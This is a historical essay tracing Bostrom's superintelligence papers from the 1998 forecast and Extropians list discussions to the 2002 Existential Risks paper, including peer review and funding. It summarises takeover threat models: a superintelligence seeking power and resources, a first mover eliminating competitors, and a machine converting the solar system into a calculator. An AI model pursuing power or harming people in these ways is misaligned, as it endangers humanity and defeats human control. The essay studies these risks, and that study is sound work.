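# Nick Bostrom's papers on superintelligence, from a 1998 futures journal to Oxford University Press

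## Who Nick Bostrom is, and the question of where his arguments came from

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who spent most of his career at the University of Oxford. He is best known for arguing that machines much smarter than people could cause a catastrophe for humanity. He developed the argument in publications between 1998, when he was a doctoral student in London, and 2014, when Oxford University Press brought out his book *Superintelligence*. Some of the most prominent people who have since adopted the argument work in the technology industry, which raises the question of whether it came from Silicon Valley or from academic philosophy.

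Critics often give the first answer, or something close to it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, blames technology "prophets" for the story, and Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* (2016) lists Silicon Valley investors and billionaires among those who believe it. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, suggests something in between, that Bostrom brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas that emerged at the margins of academic thought".

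Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. The paper leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, so it could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community as a whole do not qualify either, because Bostrom thinks they are too loosely joined together to count as intellects.

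The argument for danger then has four steps:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and people may well build it.
2. Its goals could be almost anything. Great intelligence does not bring human values along with it.
3. Most goals would lead it to seek power and resources, because power and resources help with nearly any goal.
4. A superintelligence that sought these things and did not care about people could therefore be catastrophic.

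In the 2003 paper, Bostrom grants that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral thinking, but says that its designers would have to choose its original motivations. On this view, the word "wisdom" in the definition doesn't conflict with step 2, because a wise machine could work out what is right without wanting to do it, and so might not be safe. Much of the later philosophical dispute is about whether moral understanding and motivation can be separated this cleanly.

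### London, Yale and Oxford

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom took a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, and a master's at Stockholm in philosophy and physics. In 1996 he moved to London, where he wrote a thesis in computational neuroscience for a master's at King's College and then began a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE), which he finished in 2000. Khatchadourian reports that his dissertation centred on the doomsday argument, which is probabilistic reasoning about how long humanity is likely to last, and that it baffled his advisers, who mostly left him alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick nonetheless chose it for a Routledge series of outstanding dissertations.

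Bostrom lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and came to Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2003 on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship. A University of Oxford faculty page confirms both posts. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 and was also a professor from 2008. His CV lists no positions in California.

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes how Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, that Martin meant to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of that paid for a few researchers for three years.

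Sandberg (2024) gives the later accounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Elon Musk became a donor only after the 2014 book. Silicon Valley eventually paid for much of Bostrom's institute, but the large grants came too late to have funded the publications that made his name. Some of the roughly £760,000 from the earlier private donors may also have come from Silicon Valley. Martin had made his money in computing too, though not in the Valley.

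Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024, according to the institute's farewell statement. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", in a remark that the Oxford Times reprinted. But Ough quotes a former senior staff member who thought the institute had badly harmed itself by being uncooperative. Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Since 2024 Bostrom has worked outside the university, as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

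### The Extropians list and the World Transhumanist Association

In the 1990s Bostrom was a transhumanist, a supporter of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence, and many of the people he associated with were online. His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes the movement from the inside. In 1992 Max More, a Briton who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute ("extropy" was their term for the opposite of entropy). It ran conferences and an email list, the Extropians list, where people argued about artificial intelligence, life extension, nanotechnology and copying minds into computers. The politics were libertarian, at least at first.

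Bostrom joined the list in 1996, while he was at the LSE. It was a Californian list with an international membership, and its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson; Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience student who later worked at Bostrom's institute and wrote its history; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Bostrom concedes that the quality of such email discussions varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best of them were in some respects far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He took part in the list, so he is not a neutral judge, but this is a striking claim for an academic philosopher to make about the sources of his own field.

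One message shows how British philosophy and Californian futurism overlapped in Bostrom's work. On 4 August 1998 he sent the futurist mailing list *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a short text that opened with the question "What is superintelligence?" Its definition is nearly the same as the one he published in 2003, including the mention of general wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills. Bostrom then asks how to maximise the chances that superintelligences will benefit humans rather than harm them, and calls for economists, philosophers, military strategists and science-fiction writers to help. He signed the message from the Department of Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the LSE.

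By Bostrom's account, he and the British utilitarian David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association earlier that year, though Khatchadourian dates the founding to 1997. Bostrom says they wanted a more "academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the cultishness that critics saw in the earlier groups and open to people of any politics. The association's founding documents were a declaration of principles and a long list of questions and answers, which Bostrom produced with comments from more than fifty people. The August message looks like a draft entry for that list. The association also published an online scholarly journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, so a movement Bostrom had helped to organise ran one of the outlets he published in.

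In 1996 he sent the list a message that did him lasting damage. In it he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and wrote out a racial slur. In January 2023, after learning that a critic was likely to publish the message, he released it himself with an apology repudiating it. According to Ough, the university suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Bostrom says he later asked the university whether the affair had played any part in the closure of his institute, and that the university said it had not.

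### The older argument of I. J. Good

The central idea is older than both the list and Silicon Valley's interest in it. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Turing said that even if such machines were kept subservient by turning off the power now and then, people should "feel greatly humbled". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had once worked under Turing, stated the idea more fully.

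Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

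Good ended the sentence with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom left out this condition when he quoted the passage in his 2005 history, which is odd, because he had by then spent several years worrying about that problem of control.

Good does not dwell on it. He begins his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. To value the machine, he starts from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and proposes a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He then acknowledges the danger in half a sentence, remarking that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. When weighing the machine's value, though, he offers no argument about what it would want or why it might not be docile. Of the four steps, he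 gives a reason to believe the first and hints at the fourth, but omits the second and third.

Good's paper, which contains the most famous passage in the field, carries an Oxford address, but he drafted it before he had a job there. The title page lists Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton, a few miles away. Good explains in a note that the paper grew out of talks he gave at a conference of the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. The California talk was at a neuropsychiatric institute and not to anyone in the computer business. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and thanks a typist at "IDA", the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American military research organisation. According to his CV, on Virginia Tech's website, he was a consultant there from 1962 to 1964 and held the Oxford fellowship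 from 1964 to 1967. A biography at the University of St Andrews gives the same dates.

### What it means for someone to have checked a paper

Addresses and refereeing are both evidence about whether work is academic. In refereeing, also called peer review, specialists other than the editor judge a piece before publication. They look for bad reasoning and for literature the author has missed, and they advise on whether the piece adds enough to be worth printing. They do not certify that its conclusion is true, which would hardly be possible in philosophy. How strictly they referee depends a great deal on the kind of publication.

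An author submits an ordinary article to a refereed journal without being invited. The editor sends the manuscript to one or more specialists, often without the author's name, and they recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. At the leading philosophy journals, rejection is by far the most likely outcome. Some periodicals that call themselves journals don't meet this standard.

An invited paper begins with an editor asking a particular author to write it. The editor may still send it to referees and may still reject it, but the bar is usually lower because someone has already decided that the author is worth publishing.

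Conference volumes vary most in how they review papers. Some organisers have every full paper refereed, while others accept speakers based on an abstract and print whatever those speakers submit. A university press typically asks outside readers to report on a proposal or manuscript, then needs approval from a committee of academics. The readers normally know who the author is, and they are advising a publisher that also has to sell the book. They can judge the whole argument, but they are unlikely to check each page of a long book as closely as a good journal's referees check a twenty-page article.

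A piece's label does not show which of these it went through. The "Journal papers" section of Bostrom's CV includes several working papers that no journal had published. It also lists, as a 2006 article in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, a paper with the same title as one he had published in a conference volume in 2003. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) itself published Sandberg's history of the institute, which Oxford's research archive marks as "Reviewed (other)", a phrase that could refer to almost any kind of review.

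Bostrom and his colleagues also placed little value on the system. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". But the institute was short of money in its early years, and Sandberg remembers its researchers feeling strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as such. Refereed work from that period may therefore reflect what a funder or a faculty expected as much as where the ideas came from.

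Each of Bostrom's publications on superintelligence raises five questions. The first is where he wrote it, which may differ from the address at the top. The second is who checked it and how independent of him they were. The third is whom he cites and thanks, since footnotes and acknowledgements can show a debt to an email list that readers wouldn't guess from his university address. The fourth is what the piece added to what Good and others had already said. The fifth is whether specialists replied to it in print, and whether their objections changed what Bostrom wrote next.

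## The 1998 paper on how soon superintelligence might come

Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), sets out a case for believing that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Most of the argument is arithmetic about computers, followed by some neuroscience, and the paper barely discusses danger.

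Forecasting computers was an unusual project for a doctoral student in philosophy, but Bostrom had already written a justification for it. In April 1997, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction". On 5 October he told the Extropians list, in a post called *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), that he was writing a paper on superintelligence. He wanted to defend a view that people on the list already held, by spelling out why "most of thinks" (he evidently left out "us") that superintelligence might well arrive within 30 or 40 years, and to do so without relying on nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom.

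In the rest of the post, Bostrom made a serious point through a joke about training twenty poodles to carry out the basic steps of a Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle perform any computation. Their brains would then run as software on an enormous computer. The majority would decide each output, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. With the right program, the poodles would together perform at the level of a genius. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied with doubts about how much computing power it would take to find such a program by brute force. As Bostrom quotes him, Finney thought it might require simulating much of the biosphere as well as the brains in it, which would be four or five orders of magnitude harder.

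### How much computing power a brain needs

The paper's first question is when computers will be as powerful as a human brain. Bostrom makes two estimates. For the higher one, he multiplies the number of neurons by the number of connections (synapses) that each has, the rate at which signals cross them and the information in each signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

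He rounds this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, without explaining why one bit of signal should count as one operation. He thinks the true figure cannot be much higher and could be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which probably makes much of the activity redundant. He concedes that the exact timing of signals may matter, which could raise the figure tenfold. At the rate computers were improving, a tenfold increase would add only three to five years.

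The lower estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He started with the retina because engineers already knew how to make a computer do part of its job, such as finding the edges of objects. He worked out how much computing that took and scaled it up to the whole brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a figure of about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousandth of Bostrom's. The article appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom announced it to the list in March 1998.

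Bostrom argues that Moravec's estimate, which extrapolates from the retina to the whole brain, is if anything too high. Finding edges is a basic task, so evolution has probably made the retina efficient at it, and the parts of the brain that handle higher thinking should leave more room for optimization. But engineers can only replace a thousand neurons with a short program if they know what those neurons do, and they knew this for the retina but not for most of the cortex. Bostrom admits that they might have to build a whole working brain before they could find out. In that case, the first human-level AI would need far more computing power than Moravec's figure, which would apply only from the second one onward.

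Bostrom converts these figures into dates using Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a steady rate. He considers doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and counts the doublings needed from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Doublings needed | If power doubles every 12 months | If power doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
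|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, rounded) | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | none given |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | 17.3 | Early 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom gives the dates 2015 and 2024 for the rounded figure of 10¹⁷, but they match the unrounded one, a difference of only a year or two. He also says that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer, since they don't usually get to use the world's best supercomputer.

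A bigger problem is that Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012, and all his dates for the higher estimate fall after that. For the later years, he lists technologies that might keep the trend going, such as chips with more layers, new materials and large numbers of processors working in parallel. The list is reasonable evidence that computers would keep improving, but not of how fast.

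In June 1997 another member of the list, Carl Feynman (1997), had warned that Moore's law was a rule of thumb and that earlier periods of exponential growth had all ended, usually without anyone seeing it coming. His example was commercial air transport, which he said had improved exponentially from 1903 to 1970 and then hardly at all.

Bostrom also uses hardware to explain why AI disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s. He says computers then had about the power of an insect's brain and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. He quotes Moravec on why the computing power available to AI researchers stayed at that level for so long. Computing got cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, as researchers went from supercomputers costing $10 million in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. If this is right, the early failures don't show that AI is impossible, though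 they also don't show that hardware was the only thing missing.

### Software by copying the brain

Human-level intelligence would require software as well as a fast computer, and Bostrom doubted that anyone would create it by writing down what people know. Staff on the CYC project had been trying this for over a decade, entering facts and rules into a database by hand. He favored building an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, and letting it learn from experience as a child does.

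Researchers usually trained such networks with backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. Bostrom thought this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. He also couldn't see where the right answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together. It needs no right answers, and neuroscientists believed the brain used it. Bostrom guessed that the brain had perhaps two or three learning rules and that researchers were close to finding them.

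The network would also need a suitable structure to start from. If evolution had given every human ability its own complicated wiring, neuroscientists would have to work all of it out before anyone could copy it. Bostrom gives several reasons to think that the wiring is simpler than this:

- When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, the region became sensitive to visual features.
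- People who have been blind from an early age use the visual part of the cortex to read Braille.
- The cortex looks much the same from one region to another, and even from one species to another.
- The human brain pulled ahead of other animals' brains over a fairly short period, too short for evolution to have written in much detailed knowledge.

He acknowledges that some older parts of the brain are less flexible. People who lose the hippocampus can no longer form new memories of facts and events, and no other region takes over. He also considers whales and dolphins, which have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. He suggests that they may merely lack a basic drive to learn about abstract relationships. That could be true, but he has no evidence for it.

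These experiments are good evidence that regions of the cortex can take over each other's functions, but weaker evidence that scientists will soon understand how any region works, which the forecast depends on. Bostrom's estimate of how long that would take was "a wild guess: something like fifteen years". About a page later, after listing promising laboratory tools, he wrote that it was "reasonable to suppose" that the knowledge might arrive by 2012.

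This part of the paper draws more on Bostrom's studies in London than on the list. He had just studied computational neuroscience at King's College, and he cites his own 1996 manuscript on how the cortex stores memories. Most of the other works he cites here are by neuroscientists, and several of them were published in *Science* and *Nature*.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom then argues that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. His main reason, like I. J. Good's, is that AIs would help build better AIs, although his draft of the paper doesn't cite Good. He adds that hardware would keep getting faster, that investors would pay more once AI reached human level, and that AIs could copy skills from one another. Unlike a person who has mastered physics, an AI could pass on its skill by having another AI load its program, and the second AI would immediately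 perform just as well.

Faster hardware alone would only produce what Bostrom calls "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs at a higher speed. "Strong" superintelligence would also be better in quality. In the FAQ he sent to the list in August 1998, Bostrom remarks that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. So the case for strong superintelligence depends mainly on AIs improving AIs, which Bostrom covers in two sentences.

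Bostrom discusses danger only when he asks whether people will choose to build superintelligence. He thinks they will, because every step is profitable, armies also want AI, and there is no obvious place to stop. He grants that some people might see superintelligence as a threat to human supremacy or even survival, and might try to have it banned. He says it is "a contentious topic" whether programmers could make it obedient, or at least harmless, but predicts that development will probably go ahead with or without a guarantee of safety. He treats the danger here as something that might slow development, and doesn't discuss what a superintelligence would want or why it might hurt anyone.

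### What Bostrom was telling the list about danger

This omission is surprising because Bostrom had been thinking about machines' motives for at least a year. In January 1997, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) asked the list to imagine a superintelligence that understood itself completely and could rewire itself at will. If its owners rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would see that it could switch on the pleasure directly, and it would lose interest in physics. Bostrom's solution was to give it a goal outside itself. If it wanted to solve the problem, making itself feel good or believe that it had succeeded would not help. He also warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to superintelligences.

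That August, Bostrom (1997) considered what would happen if one group got there first. He was answering a list member who expected progress to become so fast that minutes would feel like geological ages. Bostrom objected that somebody would still have to assemble new hardware, which takes time. But he thought the leader would realistically be months ahead and could use the lead "to eliminate all competition". By September 1998 another member was joking on the list about Bostrom's "singleton thesis". A singleton is an agent or order that has no serious rival and can set policy for the whole world.

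The longest exchange was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who at the time wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. On 4 December 1998, Bostrom (1998) replied that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chances of surviving. Three days later, Yudkowsky told him that making sure AIs were kind to humans would be immoral. He compared the coming change to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom (1998) answered that people should try to climb into the driver's seat, and the earlier the better.

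Bostrom proposed that people steer a superintelligence by defining a moral system that placed great value on human survival and giving the machine a strong desire to live by it. He expected the machine to understand the system easily, but to act on it only if someone had given it the desire to. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, Bostrom wrote, "Then possibly we're fucked".

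By the end of 1998, Bostrom already held much of the view that later made him famous, including the idea that intelligence does not guarantee good motives. When he announced the forecasting paper in October 1997, he planned for it to also discuss whether people could control a superintelligence. He left this out of the draft he finished two months later. He told Yudkowsky that he hoped to write a separate paper on control during the Christmas holiday.

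### The London draft and the "Oxford" version

The version of the paper now on Bostrom's website is headed "Oxford University". Like Good's paper, it has an Oxford address that its author didn't have when he wrote it. Bostrom (1997) signed the draft of 10 December 1997 from the LSE's philosophy department, more than five years before he came to Oxford. The website gives the original date, but a reader who looked only at the heading would think he wrote the paper at Oxford.

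The two versions have the same numbers and almost the same argument. The draft reads more as if it were written for the list. In it, Bostrom uses the word "artilect", which the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had coined for an artificial intellect, and worries about an "artilect revolution". He also reports de Garis's prediction of a great war between "cosmists", who want to build superior machines, and "terras", who want to stop. The later version omits all of this and cites de Garis only on computer hardware. It also has more neuroscience and often replaces "I" with "the author".

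The draft's passage on danger is just as short, but Bostrom later changed it. In the draft he wonders whether people could contain the danger, and in the later version whether they could arrange the machines' "motivation systems" to make them safe. He also changed the last lines, from guaranteeing that AIs would obey humans forever to guaranteeing that AIs will never harm humans. He probably made these changes for the October 1998 revision, while he was arguing about motives on the list.

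Bostrom thanks five people for especially helpful comments: Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey. At least four of them took part in the Extropians list. At least two were in California, though not in Silicon Valley. In the list's September 1998 debate on the future of AI, Finney (1998) posted through an internet host in Santa Barbara, and Hanson signed himself from the University of California, Berkeley. Sandberg was a student in Sweden. Feynman's email address belonged to a software company in Massachusetts, so he probably lived near Boston. It is unclear where McCluskey was living.

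They could be critical readers. Feynman doubted that exponential trends last, and Hanson spent much of the September debate attacking the idea that AI would make economic growth explode. In October 1997, Finney (1997) had pointed out that the great change everyone was predicting always seemed to be 20 to 30 years away. But these critics shared Bostrom's interests and mostly knew him from the same mailing list.

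Bostrom gives the paper's place of publication as the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, volume 2, 1998. Almost nothing is known about this journal, including who edited it, who published it and whether it used referees, so there is not enough evidence to describe the paper as peer-reviewed. García Landa's *A Bibliography of Literary Theory, Criticism and Philology* has an entry for the journal, but lists only Bostrom's article. The Taiwan-based *Journal of Futures Studies* was also on its second volume at the time, but nothing beyond the similar name connects it to Bostrom's paper. Its November 1997 articles covered subjects such as food irradiation and Taiwan's labour movement. *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted Bostrom's paper in 2006.

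### The *Futures* article and its critics

Bostrom wrote a shorter and more cautious version of the paper in 2000. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) argues that human-level AI might well appear within fifty years. In it, Bostrom thanks the same five people as in the 1998 paper, in almost the same words. *Futures*, a much better-known journal, published the article in 2003 and organised a symposium around it. *Futures* is a peer-reviewed journal from the large academic publisher Elsevier, according to Wikipedia's *Futures (journal)*, but that doesn't establish whether this article was peer reviewed.

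The estimates of the brain's power are the same, but Bostrom now uses a slower doubling time of two years. IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene that would reach 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. From there, he calculates that the best supercomputers will match his higher estimate before 2019. He adds a second route to the software. Tiny machines might one day take a frozen brain apart and record every neuron and synapse, so that a computer could simulate the brain without anyone needing to understand how it thinks. He concedes that this sounds like science fiction.

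Most of the new material is about what would happen next. Bostrom expects four immediate consequences:

1. People could copy artificial minds as cheaply as any other software, so there could soon be a great many of them.
2. Machines would quickly overtake humans. With a two-year doubling time, fourteen years of better hardware would make them over a hundred times faster.
3. Research in other fields would speed up.
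4. The machines would be able to make their own plans, so it would be wrong to think of them merely as tools.

On the fourth point, Bostrom says that if people can control the machines' motives, the machines might become a class of highly capable "slaves", and he predicts intense ethical debate. He doesn't say what happens if people can't control them. He is also less sure about runaway progress than he was in 1998. He thinks AI research might bring diminishing returns once researchers have made the easy improvements, and he sees no clear way to tell whether it will.

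Five people wrote commentaries, and Bostrom answered them in the next issue. This was the first time critics had discussed his work on superintelligence together in an academic journal. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom says he had defended three claims: that there is a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the effects would be immense, and that people should therefore take the possibility seriously. One commentator, Ellen Jenkins, agreed with the third claim but objected to other parts of his case. His summary makes the article sound bolder than it was. The article had concluded that nobody was entitled to dismiss the possibility, and a possibility can be worth taking seriously without being very probable.

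### How the forecast has held up

Bostrom added four postscripts to the 1998 paper, which show how his views changed. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a supercomputer with a speed of 10¹³ operations a second, which was on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing faster than he had expected, mainly because of IBM's plans for Blue Gene. By October 2005 the fastest Blue Gene machine had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This was only about a quarter of the speed he had expected for that year, but it was well above Moravec's figure, and it came within the range of 2004 to 2008.

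The 2005 postscript also discusses Blue Brain, a Swiss project that was starting to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in much more detail than Bostrom had assumed was necessary. He calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly two hundred times his original upper estimate. Even this looks too low, because using the 10¹¹ neurons in his own paper would make it ten times higher. He may have been counting only the cortex. Bostrom treated the number as an upper limit, and intelligence may not need so much detail, but the increase shows how much his original estimate depended on his guess that simplified neurons would be enough.

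Supercomputers passed the higher estimate within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. Summit, an American machine, exceeded 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku exceeded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Between 1997 and 2020 the record doubled about every 15 months on average, almost exactly midway between his two assumptions. The *Futures* article's date of "before 2019" was also right, though partly by luck, because Blue Gene was slower than he had expected and the machines that followed it improved faster.

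Bostrom was less confident about AI itself. In the last postscript, from March 2008, he explained that he had deliberately written "the case for", and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. This is consistent with the wording of the original paper, but anyone who had read only the abstract could easily have thought he was predicting superintelligence by that date.

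In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked people at two AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI researchers for their forecasts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075. Fewer than a third of the people they approached replied, and one of the conferences was for people working on human-level AI, who are likely to be optimistic about it.

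Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought Müller and Bostrom's survey misleading, ran his own poll in 2016 on superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. More than nine in ten of those who answered said it was over 25 years away or would never come. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* covered the poll and gave the experts' view as "Not much". The two polls conflict less than this suggests, because "over 25 years" meant any time after 2041, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected superintelligence to come some time after human-level AI. AI has changed so much since then that both polls are now mainly of historical interest.

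Bostrom's worst mistake was about software. He expected researchers to learn the brain's methods from neuroscience, perhaps by 2012. That year, a network trained with backpropagation, the method he had said would not scale, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's most capable AI systems, which have many billions of connections, also learn by backpropagation. The method needs right answers to learn from, and ordinary text provides them when a network is trained to predict the next word. Bostrom was right that large networks would learn from experience rather than from knowledge people typed in, but neuroscience contributed much less to this than he expected.

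In late 2026, AI systems can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They don't yet outdo the best people in practically every field, so they are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. But 2033 is still about seven years away, and his forecast could still come true, even though it looked far too early for most of the time since he made it. The odds of less than 50% that he gave in 2008 may have been too low.

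## The 2002 and 2003 papers that made a machine's goals the danger

In his 1998 forecast, Bostrom mentioned the danger of superintelligence only as something that might slow its development. He gave the danger more attention in papers from 2002 and 2003. In both, it comes from the goals people give a machine, which may not be the ones they intended. The 2002 paper covers this in a few lines. The 2003 paper is only six pages long, but it contains much of his later argument, including the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

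### The machine that turned the solar system into a calculator

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys threats to humanity's future. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. Car theft, for example, affects one person, who can recover, while genocide affects a whole people, who may not. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential.

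The second half of this definition means a disaster can be existential even if nobody dies. Bostrom names four types, borrowing some of the words from T. S. Eliot. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", they do develop, but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

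Superintelligence could cause a bang or a shriek. Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He ranks the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down ahead of it. He gives no separate probability for superintelligence. He thinks it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he calls this a subjective opinion.

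The entry on superintelligence gives one example, in which somebody tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the mistake as promoting a "subgoal" to a "supergoal". A supergoal is a goal the machine pursues for its own sake (his later work calls this a final goal), and a subgoal is a step towards it. People want the answer to a mathematical problem for some further purpose, and they don't want to die for it. A machine whose supergoal was to find the answer would have no further purpose to make it hold back.

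Bostrom shows here what could go wrong but hardly argues that it would. He assumes that the machine's intelligence would give it enough power to do all this, and he doesn't explain why programmers would make such a crude mistake or fail to notice it in time. He is clearer in a footnote, where he dismisses the idea, which he says is common in the mass media, that humans will be wiped out in a conventional war against robots about as clever as they are.

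Bostrom probably got the example from someone else. He refers readers to an online work by Eliezer Yudkowsky for further analysis, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* has a section on an error called "subgoal stomp". The scenario may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, according to the Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*. In that version, the machine is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The terms "subgoal" and "supergoal" were also familiar on the Extropians list by 2000, before Bostrom used them in this paper.

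But Bostrom had already seen why a machine with no hostility to people might kill them. In March 1999 a list member, Billy Brown, wrote that he couldn't imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not, and said that if the machine would be even slightly better off with the atoms in people's bodies, everyone could end up dead unless someone had made sure it was ethical.

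### A transhumanist journal with referees

The 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Bostrom and David Pearce had founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It is now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. According to its *Journal History*, the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004, and its editors have historically accepted about 20% of submissions. In *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*, Blackford (2008) lists the first four editors as Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Mark Walker and James Hughes.

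Bostrom did not accept his own paper. Walker, a research associate at the University of Toronto, had taken over as editor in March 2001, and he still signed *New Volume of the Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2002) as editor-in-chief in the month the paper appeared.

The journal used referees. In late 1998 Hanson, then the editor, told the Extropians list that he was looking for people qualified to review submissions. He asked volunteers to send a paragraph about their expertise and said the slowest evaluation so far had taken three weeks, which is very fast for an academic journal. Walker (2001), in *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism*, promised to hold law papers to the standards of law journals and engineering papers to those of engineering journals. Bostrom thanks "several anonymous referees" in *Existential Risks*, and Oxford's research archive marks the paper as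 peer reviewed.

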